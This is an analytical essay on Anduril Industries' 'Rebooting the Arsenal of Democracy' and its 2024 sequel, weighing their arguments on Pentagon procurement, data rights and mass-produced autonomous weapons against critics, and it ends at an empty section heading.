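# Anduril's "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy": the argument, its critics and its influence

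## What Anduril published, and the defense market it set out to change

"Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy" is a mission document that Anduril Industries, an American weapons company, published on a dedicated website in June 2022. It argued that the United States was losing the technology it needed to deter China and other rivals, because its established weapons makers had almost stopped innovating and the government's way of buying weapons gave them little reason to start again. Anduril proposed a different kind of supplier, one that puts software first, pays for its own development and sells finished products. In August 2024 the company published a sequel, "Rebuild the Arsenal", which argues mainly that the United States and its allies should build autonomous vehicles and weapons by the tens of thousands.

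Anduril issued the 2022 document under its own name. Trae Stephens, a co-founder, published a short companion essay on 6 June 2022 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine for people who work in national security. *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022) ends by appealing to government leaders, entrepreneurs, and engineers who wanted a higher purpose than building photo filters. Anduril hoped to sell to the government and hire the engineers, and Stephens, also a venture capitalist, invests in entrepreneurs. The company stood to gain from nearly every reform it recommended, though these interests don't make the argument wrong.

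### The company and its software

Anduril was founded in 2017. Its best-known founder, Palmer Luckey, created the Oculus virtual-reality headset as a teenager and sold it to Facebook in 2014, for $2 billion according to Fortune (2024). That same year he met Trae Stephens at a retreat held by Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where Stephens's job was to find defense startups to back. Stephens had previously worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to intelligence agencies and armed forces. According to Harrison and Maini's *Anduril Industries*, an admiring profile from the research arm of an investment firm, Stephens looked for two years, found nothing worth funding, and decided that the country needed a new prime contractor able to compete with Lockheed Martin. Facebook then ousted Luckey. He says it did so because he had donated to a pro-Trump group, which Facebook denies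 was the reason. *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, published by Arena, says the two men's model was Stark Industries, the fictional arms maker in *Iron Man*.

They recruited Matt Grimm and Brian Schimpf, now the chief executive, from Palantir, and Joe Chen from Oculus. Founders Fund made the first investment. Christian Brose, formerly Senator John McCain's principal adviser, joined as chief strategy officer in 2018.

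Harrison and Maini also report that Anduril hired lobbyists in its first week and met members of Congress within days. Several founders had watched Palantir struggle to sell to the government until it sued for its first contracts, and they concluded that a defense startup has to work on the purchasing rules as well as the product. The mission document makes most sense as part of that effort. In the document and in statements around it, Anduril presented itself as one of many small challengers. It is no longer small. Its revenue reached about $2.2 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a contract under which the Army may spend up to $20 billion.

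Most of what Anduril sells runs on Lattice, its software platform, which Schimpf (2023) explained to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*. Lattice combines data from sensors made by Anduril or other companies into a live picture of everything happening in an area. It detects, tracks and classifies objects, shows them to an operator who decides how to respond, and sends that decision as a task to a drone or an interceptor. An addition that Anduril launched in May 2023 lets a group of different uncrewed vehicles carry out a mission under human supervision without an operator steering each one.

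In Schimpf's example, a drone that people pilot and monitor by hand needs a crew of a dozen. Thousands of cheap aircraft would be of little use if each needed twelve people, so the later case for large numbers depends on software that lets a few people direct many machines.

In arms control, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Anduril uses "autonomous" much more loosely, for a submarine that navigates by itself or a tower that recognizes a person crossing a border. Harrison and Maini describe the company's aim as automating the work up to pulling the trigger, which would leave that step to a person.

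### The phrase from 1940

Franklin Roosevelt made the phrase famous in *America, the Arsenal of Democracy*, a radio address of 29 December 1940, almost a year before the United States entered the Second World War. He told Americans that the Europeans fighting Germany wanted "the implements of war, the planes, the tanks, the guns, the freighters", not American soldiers, and that supplying these would keep the war away from the United States. He appealed to plant owners, managers and workers to produce munitions without holding back, and warned that makers of consumer and luxury goods would have to give way wherever defense needed their machines and raw materials.

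Anduril adopts the goal of the wartime drive but not most of its method. Schimpf told Congress that the company's mission recalls that drive, but that the country cannot repeat it through huge new government organizations, unlimited resources or central industrial policy. He said the country should instead rely on competition and private investment, and "reboot" the system that produced the first arsenal. This is a rather selective use of history, since the wartime arsenal owed a great deal to the government direction that Schimpf rules out. Anduril's purpose also differs from Roosevelt's, since he wanted to arm countries already at war, whereas Anduril mainly wants to prevent a war by convincing an attacker that it would fail or lose too much.

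Other organizations also use the phrase "Arsenal of Democracy." Anduril's 2024 sequel cites two reports with the phrase in their titles from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Juul and Littleford (2025) used it in the title of *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, a Progressive Policy Institute memo on the cost and slowness of American arms production. The phrase alone is therefore poor evidence of Anduril's influence.

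### One buyer and a few large sellers

The market that Anduril wanted to change differs from almost any other because it is built around one customer, the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* defines the industry as the network of organizations and facilities that supplies the government, above all the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025. A company with a new bomber can sell it at home only to the government and needs the government's permission to sell it abroad, so companies seldom build what the department does not ask for.

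The prime contractors, or primes, are the few large companies that hold most major weapons contracts and pass parts of the work to smaller suppliers. Defense One (2022), reporting on a Pentagon study of competition, said their number had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records both the view that consolidation reduced capacity and competition and the view that the industry's present shape was a necessary outcome.

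Manuel (2014), in *Contract Types*, divides government contracts mainly by who bears the risk when costs rise. Suppose a company agrees to develop a radar that both sides expect to cost $100 million, but it ends up costing $140 million. Under a fixed-price contract at $110 million, the company loses $30 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $10 million, the government pays $150 million, and the company earns the same fee it would have earned without the overrun. Governments accept cost-plus terms because nobody can price a truly new machine in advance, and few companies would attempt one at their own risk. Intermediate forms include incentive contracts, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists among the four types that federal agencies use most.

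Anduril wants to abandon the cost-plus arrangement. Usually, the department writes a detailed specification and pays a prime contractor to develop the product. Anduril uses its own money to develop a product for a problem it believes the military has, then offers it for sale. It calls this building "to mission" instead of "to spec". If the product fails or nobody wants it, the company bears the loss.

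Cost-plus contracts also help explain why the military buys what defense specialists call exquisite weapons, which are highly capable, expensive, slow to build, and bought in small numbers. The standard example is a stealth bomber. Anduril's *Rebuild the Arsenal* argues that the habit sustains itself. Because the military gets a new aircraft or ship so rarely, officials add every requirement they can think of, which makes it even more expensive and rare. According to the paper, the primes have no reason to object, since complexity keeps competitors out and the government covers the extra cost. This account is plausible, but it comes from a competitor of the primes, and even Anduril grants that the country still needs some exquisite systems.

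The worst obstacle for a newcomer is the gap between a successful prototype and a production contract, known in the industry as the "valley of death". A young company wins a modest research award and builds something that works. It must then keep paying salaries while the armed service that liked the prototype finds money for production in a budget that officials drew up long before. Schimpf told Congress in 2023 that it had "never been easier" for a new company to get prototype funding, but large orders remained scarce.

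### From better purchasing to more weapons

The first version of Anduril's argument is mainly about these purchasing rules. This description of the full 2022 document relies on Stephens's essay and the two most useful accounts of the document: *Anduril releases mission document*, an outline on the procurement blog Acquisition Talk, and *Defense contracting is broken. Here's how to fix it*, a commentary by Rodriguez (2022) for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The company set out four principles (outpace the threat, build to the mission, put software first, control defense budgets), then five causes of failure and five recommendations. All five recommendations concern how the government buys. The company said the government should give large contracts to software companies, choose winners by testing products instead of reading proposals, claim fewer rights over vendors' software, sign contracts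 faster, and use existing programs. Neither account mentions a call for many more weapons.

Stephens's essay has the same emphasis. It opens with the war in Ukraine, then a little over three months old. It mentions artificial intelligence once, to say that a Tesla contains more of it than any US military vehicle. A few sentences cover China's rearmament, its victories in Pentagon war games and its speed in fielding new weapons. Stephens does not mention Lattice, and presents uncrewed systems mainly as a way to save money on dull or dangerous jobs. He sees the problem as inferior technology and a process that rewards delay, and promises better equipment while "saving taxpayers billions of dollars".

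The company kept this version in circulation. Luckey recorded an audio edition, Anduril's *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, whose description repeats the Tesla comparison. At the end of 2022, Stephens discussed the document on The Realignment podcast (*Trae Stephens*, 2022), where the topics were again Ukraine, deterrence and the defense budget.

By 20 September 2023 Anduril's emphasis had begun to shift. In testimony that day, Schimpf cited the 2022 document as the company's approach and repeated several of its recommendations on competitions almost word for word. But Schimpf also said that the key to success was producing "high quantities of the right capabilities", and described an arsenal of smaller, cheaper autonomous systems that industry could produce at scale within 18 to 24 months. In support, Schimpf quoted Brose, Anduril's own chief strategy officer, who had told the subcommittee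 earlier that year that the military needed "large quantities of smaller, lower cost, more autonomous, consumable things". The footnote to the quotation identifies Brose only as the author of *The Kill Chain*, a book on the future of war.

The August 2024 sequel is mainly about quantity. Anduril wrote that the American weapons inventory was "literally missing a zero" and that existing designs could never fill the gap in time. It proposed affordable mass, meaning large numbers of cheaper systems that supplement the most sophisticated ones and that a military can accept losing. China is now the opponent throughout, and Lattice is presented as the technology that makes simple, mass-produced designs possible. The wartime parallel is also closer to what Roosevelt meant by the "arsenal of democracy". Stephens had named scientists such as John von Neumann, whereas the sequel cites Rosie the Riveter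 and Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run. Anduril now puts less emphasis on savings. It insists that each weapon would be cheap but gives no estimate of what the whole force would cost.

New studies and Anduril's own expansion probably explain the change. Several of the studies that Anduril cites on how fast American munitions would run out appeared only in 2023, after the first document. That year the company also bought a maker of rocket motors and the developer of an uncrewed fighter aircraft, and by August 2024 it had a factory to announce. The War Zone's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril* reported that money for the plant would come from a $1.5 billion funding round, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Takes Software-Defined Approach to Hyperscale Defense Manufacturing* described the sequel as a 32-page report on that manufacturing plan. The sequel is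 both a strategic argument and a product launch, and the two are hard to separate.

On 5 December 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy". Brose (2024) submitted the sequel almost word for word as *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, including the part about the factory. One of the few changes was a note that the committee had overseen some of the war games mentioned.

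Later writers have confused the two documents. In the April 2026 version of their profile, Harrison and Maini quote a sentence about mass-producing "new kinds of autonomous military systems" and attribute it to Anduril's manifesto "Rebooting the Arsenal". The sentence comes from the 2024 sequel, as do the passages they take from the "manifesto" on Tesla's methods and on munitions running out within a week of war with China. The mistake is easy to make, because Rodriguez had used the same short title for the 2022 document and The War Zone called the sequel "Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy". But it dates the argument for mass production two years too early and places it in a document about procurement reform. Anduril made part of that argument in 2023 and made it in full only in 2024.

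## The case against the Pentagon's way of buying weapons

Anduril's 2022 argument for changing how the government buys weapons has four premises, three about the past and one about the future:

1. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, introduced a budgeting system that rewarded process over results.
2. Mergers after a Pentagon dinner in 1993 left contractors with little competition.
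3. Contractors therefore spend little of their own money on research.
4. Companies that pay for their own products and put software first will do better.

The remedy depends on what caused the decline. Better rules may reverse it if bad rules were the cause, but if the cause is that the market has only one buyer, new companies may end up behaving much like the old ones.

### McNamara's budgeting system

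McNamara came to the Pentagon from Ford. In a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, Anduril blames him for "a labyrinth of new rules", above all the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System. It says he prioritized efficiency and predictability because he did not believe the Soviet Union could out-innovate the United States. According to Rodriguez, several teams had previously competed to solve the same problem by different methods. McNamara cut the duplicates, leaving one team per project working to a detailed specification. That saves money until the team falls behind and the government has no other team working on the problem.

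Anduril cites how fast the country used to work. Builders finished the Pentagon in 16 months, the Manhattan Project took just over three years, and in the 1950s the United States produced five generations of fighter jets. But these were government projects with enormous budgets. Rodriguez notes that by 1960 the Department of Defense paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development, and no budgeting reform will restore that share. The dates also fit Anduril's explanation only loosely. In a chart that Rodriguez reproduces, development times for military aircraft rise sharply only after 1975, seven years after McNamara left office and 18 years before the dinner.

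For evidence about the present, Stephens relies on a 2018 statement by Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that the United States takes 16 years on average to turn an idea into an operational capability and China takes under seven. Although this comparison ignores how difficult the weapons were and how well they worked, and outsiders can't easily tell when a secret Chinese program began, hardly anyone defends the American pace.

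Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, writes in *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) that McNamara promoted fixed-price contracts to shift the risk of innovation onto companies. Companies bid too low, and costs overran anyway. President Nixon then brought in David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, who preferred cost-plus contracts and told officials to "fly before you buy". This history is awkward for Anduril, which blames McNamara but shares his view that companies should carry the risk. Packard, the Silicon Valley founder who came to undo McNamara's work, wanted the government to carry it. Mullins adds that most major weapons programs now use some kind of fixed-price contract. Stephens's complaint that taxpayers reimburse defense firms "for every hour they work" is therefore too sweeping.

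Acquisition Talk has a different objection. If McNamara's budgeting system did the damage, the obvious remedy is to change how the Pentagon budgets, for instance by giving officials flexible funds that they can move between projects as technology changes. None of Anduril's five recommendations does this; they call for better contracts instead.

### The dinner in 1993

After the Cold War, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited about two dozen defense executives to dinner at the Pentagon. Perry told them that the budget could not support all their companies, encouraged mergers, and offered to repay some of the cost of restructuring. One guest, Norm Augustine of Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper". Reformers now routinely open with the story. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, told it to the Senate in January 2025 to explain why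 so few prime contractors remain.

Mullins argues that the decline came first. One study she cites found that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987, during President Reagan's military buildup. Foreign competition was destroying the commercial business of shipyards and aircraft makers, leaving them dependent on the Pentagon, and takeover battles had left some with heavy debts. By 1989 the top four firms already held 99 percent of the nuclear submarine business and 97 percent of the fighter business. Mullins also cites economists who found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked defense spending, and others who concluded that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's approval.

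This is strong evidence against the dinner as the main cause, but a weaker defense of the policy, since Mullins grants that official encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some escape antitrust challenges they deserved. Mullins also agrees that concentration is dangerous, whenever it occurred. The history in the Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2026) still centers on the end of the Cold War and the "Last Supper".

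How concentrated the industry is depends on the measure. Stephens says that the ten largest defense companies take more than 80 percent of the industry's revenue. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that the five primes receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations. At that share, the ten largest companies could receive at most about two-thirds, because none of the next five is bigger than the smallest prime. Unless the market changed greatly after 2022, Stephens must be using a narrower definition of the industry that leaves out much of what the Pentagon buys.

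Stephens also says that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have just one bidder. That figure covers only major weapons, and a single bid doesn't always mean that mergers eliminated the other bidders. Once the government has chosen a fighter, only its maker can sensibly bid to build more. But mergers do sometimes reduce competition, as Anduril says. Rodriguez describes how Northrop Grumman bought a maker of rocket engines in 2018 and then denied engines to Boeing, its main rival for the contract to build new nuclear missiles.

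Anduril has been buying companies too. In Foreign Affairs, *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (Mullins, 2026) counts nine acquisitions by Anduril since 2017 and seven by Palantir since 2013. The firms say they need these deals to broaden what they offer, and Mullins points out that the older contractors said the same in the 1980s and 1990s. Anduril's purchases suggest that the pressure to merge comes from the market, and that replacing the primes would not remove it. Nine purchases do not make a newcomer a monopoly, though, and a stronger challenger may increase competition for a while.

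### Who pays for research

Stephens says that defense companies spend 1 to 4 percent of revenue on internal research and development, compared with 10 to 20 percent at major technology companies and 40 percent or more at startups. These percentages exclude the research that the government pays contractors to do, so they don't measure a contractor's total research. The startup figure is also high partly because startups have so little revenue. A contractor with revenue of $50 billion that spends 2 percent invests $1 billion, while a startup with revenue of $10 million that spends 40 percent invests $4 million.

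The comparison does support the narrower point that a company spending its own money can pursue an idea no official has asked for, which a company waiting for a specification usually can't do. Stephens blames the lack of competition. Susannah Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, puts more weight on finance in *The War Over Defense Tech* (2025), an essay in the New York Review of Books. She describes how shareholders have pressed defense companies since the 1980s to cut costs and buy back stock, and reports Augustine's complaint that investors hoping for quick profits did not want Lockheed Martin to pay for research. Sankar similarly complains about executives who care more for buybacks and dividends than for engineering. If they are right, new purchasing rules would solve only part of the problem.

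Stephens's best-known line is that there is "more AI in a Tesla than in any U.S. military vehicle". He gives no source and doesn't define "more AI", which could mean computing power, the number of trained models or the ability to drive without help. The claim may well have been true of an ordinary Army truck in 2022 by any of these measures. It is much harder to establish for *every* military vehicle, since some are classified and others, such as drones, do things no car does. A Tesla also drives on marked roads, without enemy fire or signal jamming. The companion claim, that Snapchat had better computer vision than any system the Pentagon owned, leaves out Project Maven, which had been applying computer vision to military video since before 2019. Both lines work as complaints about how slowly the Pentagon adopts commercial technology, but not as measurements of its AI.

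### Whether self-funded companies do better

Anduril's four principles describe the kind of company it thinks should take over. Putting software first, for example, means releasing a basic version early and improving it after seeing where it fails. Acquisition Talk found the last principle, controlling defense budgets, puzzling and took it to mean that a company spending its own money will keep costs down. Stephens also expects savings from competition among new entrants.

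Mullins doubts that private money will be enough. Fixed prices suit established products with clear requirements, and when the Pentagon has used them for new technology, costs have risen sharply and the government has still ended up carrying the risk. Anduril has a fair answer, because it proposes to develop a product before setting its price, which avoids the blind bidding of McNamara's time. But somebody must still pay for years of research on a product with only one possible customer. Mullins expects venture investors to steer companies towards products with commercial buyers, as happened at Palantir, though Anduril has so far been an exception.

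Few new defense-technology companies had succeeded by 2022. Stephens called SpaceX and Palantir "arguably the only two defense-technology success stories in recent decades", and both had to sue the government to compete for large contracts. He takes this as proof that the system shuts out good companies. One would also expect so few successes if few companies could survive the wait. Glickman quotes Luckey as saying in 2024 that "every defense company that had been founded by a billionaire was a success", which Luckey said he hated. This suggests the founder's wealth mattered at least as much as the business model.

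### The recommendations, and a reform already tried

Anduril recommends that the government run competitions by testing products instead of reading proposals, quickly follow every competition with a meaningful contract, and often reopen large programs to new bidders.

The Niskanen Center's reading is favorable. Rodriguez welcomes a private company that wants to restore "state capacity", the government's ability to get things done, and thinks simpler rules and more competition would help restore it. Mullins also wants state capacity but uses the term quite differently, to mean more officials who understand technology, can judge a price and can decide when the government should build something itself.

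The reforms of the 1990s were a partial test of this argument. Perry, the host of the dinner, had worked with Packard on a commission that urged the Pentagon to buy more like a business. In 1994 Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which told officials to prefer commercial products and cut the requirements on companies selling them. A senior Pentagon official said the act provided "95 percent" of what the department needed. Mullins argues that such reforms failed because the government was shedding the people who had to carry them out. Its acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999.

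The defense-technology side replies that officials ignored the law. Palantir had to invoke the 1994 act in its 2016 lawsuit to win an Army contract, and the Bulletin reports that Palantir executives say the act "may be the most violated law on the books". This is a good reply, since a rule that buyers disregard hasn't really been tried. It also partly supports Mullins, because a preference for commercial products needs officials who know what is on the market. Mullins's 2025 paper lists insufficiently bold reform among the possible explanations for the failure of the 1990s reforms, so that failure is inconclusive.

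### Data rights

Anduril has most to gain from its recommendation on data rights, which are the government's rights to use, change and share the code and technical information behind a product. Babak Siavoshy, Anduril's general counsel, set out the argument in Future, an online magazine run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Officials can negotiate special terms, but they usually choose one of four standard licenses:

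| License | Typical use | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted rights | Military software developed with private money | Use and modify the software, but on one computer only |
| Commercial license | Products also sold to ordinary customers | Whatever the vendor's usual terms allow |
| Government purpose rights | Products developed with both public and private money | Change the code and give it to another contractor for government work; after five years, the rights become unlimited |
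| Unlimited rights | Products developed with government money | Share the code with anyone for any purpose, including the vendor's commercial rivals |

Siavoshy objects mainly to government purpose rights and unlimited rights. In his invented example, a company adapts its own software for a $3 million military prototype and grants government purpose rights to get the work. The prototype succeeds, but an official then offers the code to other bidders, and a traditional contractor with cheaper engineers wins the production contract. Six years and $500 million later, the program collapses. He built the example to make his point, but the fear that the government will share a company's code with competitors is reasonable and would keep good software companies away.

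The government has reasons for asking for intellectual property rights. Siavoshy admits that a vendor can pay for one small but critical component of a system otherwise funded by taxpayers, claim private rights to it, and so lock the government into relying on that vendor. Officials call the result "Swiss cheese" rights. Acquisition Talk's *New approaches to intellectual property with Babak Siavoshy* (2022), a podcast interview, mentions the long dispute over data for maintaining the F-35 fighter. One recent estimate is that it would cost half a billion dollars to let the Pentagon do that work itself and invite bids for spare parts and repairs.

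Siavoshy proposed that the vendor keep most rights until the government had committed perhaps $20 million or $50 million, and that the government gain more rights as it invested more. Each license would cover a named program instead of the whole government. Vendors would have to meet common technical standards so that their products worked with others, but could offer alternatives such as subscriptions. Officials would have to weigh the drawbacks of demanding broad rights against the benefits. The 2022 document repeats these proposals almost point by point. The rules already allow such terms, but Anduril wanted them to be the default.

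A license limited to one program lets a company sell the same software to each agency. This suits Anduril because nearly everything it makes runs on Lattice. Acquisition Talk concedes that charging twice looks inefficient but argues that the practice stops agencies from paying to build the same thing again and rewards companies for making software that others can use.

The main objection is that the government would lose bargaining power. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* includes the argument that a government unable to repair or upgrade a system without its maker has "bought dependence". Officials have the most bargaining power before they choose a vendor. Siavoshy would put off the harder negotiation until production, when troops may already rely on the product and the vendor may be the only one who understands it. He would allow the delay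 only while the government still has other suppliers to choose from, which is the condition most likely to fail. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Anduril's wish to reopen large programs often. Common standards make it easier to plug in a rival's software, but the rival must still write it from scratch.

### A movement with many authors

Anduril's document belongs to a wider campaign. Andreessen Horowitz set up an investment practice called American Dynamism, and according to the Bulletin, the firm is investing more than $1 billion in defense technology while calling for deregulation. In October 2024 Sankar published "The Defense Reformation", a 4,000-word manifesto, on a website named after Martin Luther's theses. It has much in common with Anduril's document, but Sankar gives the 1993 dinner a larger role and blames it for a "Great Schism" between the Pentagon and commercial technology.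 In 2025 Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, published *The Technological Republic*, in which he scolds Silicon Valley for making photo-sharing apps, much as Stephens had scolded it for photo filters. In 2026 Sankar co-wrote a book that, according to its subtitle, aims to "reboot" the American industrial base.

The government has since done much of what these writers wanted. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on modernizing defense acquisition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most contracting rules, a preferred way to buy software. He also abolished the system for setting detailed requirements before the Pentagon could buy anything. Congress put officials in charge of portfolios of related programs instead of single ones, so that they could shift money more easily. In November 2025 Hegseth presented a broader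 overhaul and said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Like many other slogans, his "Arsenal of Freedom" recalls Roosevelt's.

Little of this points specifically to Anduril's document. Hegseth's attack on detailed requirements fits it well, but Packard's commission already wanted the Pentagon to buy off the shelf in 1986. Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, complained on 10 September 2001 that the Pentagon's rules were driving businesses away. In 2015 Ash Carter, a later secretary, opened an office near Google's headquarters to sign technology contracts within months. Soon afterwards, six years before Anduril published anything on the subject, Congress let the Pentagon move a successful "other transaction" prototype into production without another competition. The portfolio reform resembles something Acquisition Talk said the document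 lacked. Even the room vendors gained to negotiate data rights came through "other transactions", which leave those terms open and which NASA first used in the 1950s.

The industry's influence is easier to see in appointments and money. Michael Obadal went from a senior post at Anduril to the second-highest civilian job in the Army. Marc Andreessen sits on a Pentagon advisory board. The Bulletin examined nine AI companies with Pentagon work and found that their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, still far less than the prime contractors spend. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, who co-wrote *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), told the Bulletin that the industry now helps shape national security policy and that leading AI companies present too much regulation as a security liability.

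Glickman goes further, arguing that the new companies praise the industrial strength of the Cold War, which government planning and research money created, while backing an administration that is cutting both. She also thinks that companies built on venture capital are poorly suited to making hardware. Anduril's production record is better evidence on that point than its manifestos. On software, she quotes a former Army officer who said that Palantir recoded the data his unit put into its system so that the unit could not export it. This is one man's account of the 2010s, but broad data rights are supposed to prevent that kind of dependence.

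The new way of buying is also hard to check. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 "other transaction" agreements in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin that they also risk corruption and contracts too poorly written to hold a company to account. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements it had or which had led to production, and in September 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that its data were still poor. In July 2026 the Bulletin judged it too early to say what the new policies would achieve on a broad scale. Anduril had asked the government to "measure outputs, not inputs", but the Pentagon may struggle to measure the policies' results without better records.

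## The claim that mass-produced autonomous weapons would deter China

Anduril has given two accounts of what would deter China. In 2022 it argued that better technology would, because China would expect to face weapons that found targets and reacted faster than its own. William Hartung, a longtime critic of the arms industry, quotes the mission document in Common Dreams as predicting that future battlefields "will teem with artificially intelligent, unmanned systems". By 2024 Anduril was arguing that mass production would deter China, because China could not hope to exhaust an opponent whose factories replaced every drone and missile it lost. Brose told Congress that the United States might be ready for the first day of a great-power war but was "utterly unprepared for day 30, let alone day 300".

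The argument from numbers has four premises. The United States would run out of key munitions in less than a week of war with China. China builds more ships, aircraft, missiles and drones than the United States. Existing American weapons are too complex to build quickly at any price, so the United States cannot catch up by making more of them. Simpler, autonomous weapons would allow it to catch up.

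The Pentagon was pursuing a similar approach a year before Anduril published its full argument. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field cheap autonomous systems in large numbers within about two years. She promised to counter the Chinese military's mass "with mass of our own", a line that Hartung and the historian Michael Brenes quote in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*.

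### What the war games show

Stephens wrote in 2022 that China wins the Pentagon's war games. Most of those games are secret, so outsiders cannot check how often China won or on what assumptions. Published games have had better results for the United States. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem, in *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), also think that the United States could still win, but only narrowly.

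The claim about munitions draws on the same research. Seth Jones's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) reported that the United States would run out of some munitions in less than a week. The clearest case was a stealthy anti-ship missile, of which it had only about 450. But American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in the first three weeks of the war games, so they still had plenty to fire after the first week. Brose told Congress that the military would run out of its "critical munitions" within a week, which stretches a finding about the scarcest weapons to the whole stockpile.

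The figures are still alarming. About 4,000 of those 5,000 missiles were from the JASSM family of air-launched cruise missiles. At the production rate Anduril cites for the current version, replacing them would take more than seven years. The United States might well win the first month of fighting but have little left to fight with in the second.

War games also begin after deterrence has failed, so they can help predict who would win a war but not what would persuade Beijing not to start one. A Chinese leader who expects to take Taiwan in days will worry about the missiles already within range and hardly at all about what an American factory could deliver 300 days into the war. The ability to replace losses mainly deters an attacker who fears a long war. Building that ability could even weaken deterrence for a time, since a leader who expects the United States to be much stronger in five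 years has a reason to attack sooner.

### A missile and a car

Anduril compares a missile with a car to show how poorly the existing system produces weapons. American industry makes 525 long-range JASSM-ER missiles a year at $1.35 million each. One Tesla factory makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each. Over a year, that is about 400 to 500 times as many cars as JASSM-ERs, and each missile costs about 36 times as much as a car.

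The arithmetic is right, but a car and a weapon do very different jobs. The weapon may have to evade enemy radar, or sit in storage for years and then work perfectly the only time it is used.

The size of the order probably matters more. The Pentagon asked for 550 of these missiles in its 2024 budget, roughly what the production line could make. Suppose a plant, its tools and its engineers cost $500 million a year whatever the output. That would add about $950,000 to the price of each missile if the plant made 525 a year, but only $2,000 to the price of each car if it made 250,000. Even a very simple missile would be expensive if the government bought so few. The missiles bring in about $700 million a year, while the cars bring in between $7.7 billion and $9.6 billion, which gives Tesla far more money to improve the way it makes them.

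Anduril's other example, the Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, has the same weakness. When Ukraine used up American stocks, new missiles were two to three years away and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to bring workers out of retirement. But Raytheon's chief executive said in 2022 that the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger for about 18 years, and production of any product would be hard to restart after a gap that long.

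Defense Secretary Hegseth told a House committee in April 2026 that he wanted established companies to supply two to four times as many critical munitions, according to Manufacturing Dive. If they succeed, that would undercut Anduril's claim that even a wartime effort could not raise output much, though a fourfold increase would still fall short of the tenfold increase Anduril thinks necessary.

### Designing the weapon for the factory

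Anduril's remedy starts with the weapon's design, because a better factory can't make up for a design that is inherently hard to build. Its first rule is to let software do work that used to need expensive hardware. Brose gives the example of air defense, where armies buy a few very capable sensors because they have few trained radar operators. With Lattice, an army can instead buy more sensors, each cheaper and less capable.

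The company also prefers parts and processes that ordinary industry already uses. For one Air Force test vehicle, it makes the fuel tank by a method that toy manufacturers use for large toys. It presses the body the way other companies press fiberglass bathtubs, so any bathtub maker could become a supplier.

Anduril applied these rules to a much larger product, Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It has a commercial engine, simplified landing gear, and mechanical fasteners instead of bonded joints, which take special tools and training. Brose said that workers could assemble it like "modular, store-bought furniture". He also said that Anduril had chosen carbon fiber over aluminum for the airframe, but in 2026 company officials cited the choice of aluminum over titanium as an example of their approach. The design may have changed in between.

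Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes the production line, which reporters saw in March 2026. Each aircraft passes through 22 stations. Workers build the structure at the first four, install the landing gear, wings and engine from the twelfth onward, and use the last three only for tests. With one shift a day, an aircraft spends five days at each station. The line has almost no robots. John Malone, who runs production, came from Tesla, where he had watched too much automation nearly wreck the launch of the Model 3. Anduril has therefore mostly adopted Tesla's simple design and constant revision, and much less of its factory automation.

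Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory, near Columbus, Ohio, is supposed to be as adaptable as its products. It will use one common set of tools for everything it makes, and if a product needs a special machine, Anduril will try to redesign the product. In a crisis, managers could then move people and equipment from one weapon to another. Older contractors spread their work across many states, which wins votes in Congress but makes such moves difficult. However, putting all production in one place means that a single fire or attack could stop it.

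The plan also leaves out explosives and propellants, which need separate plants. However quickly Arsenal-1 builds missile bodies, the military cannot fire the missiles until other factories supply the motors and warheads.

### What Arsenal-1 has produced

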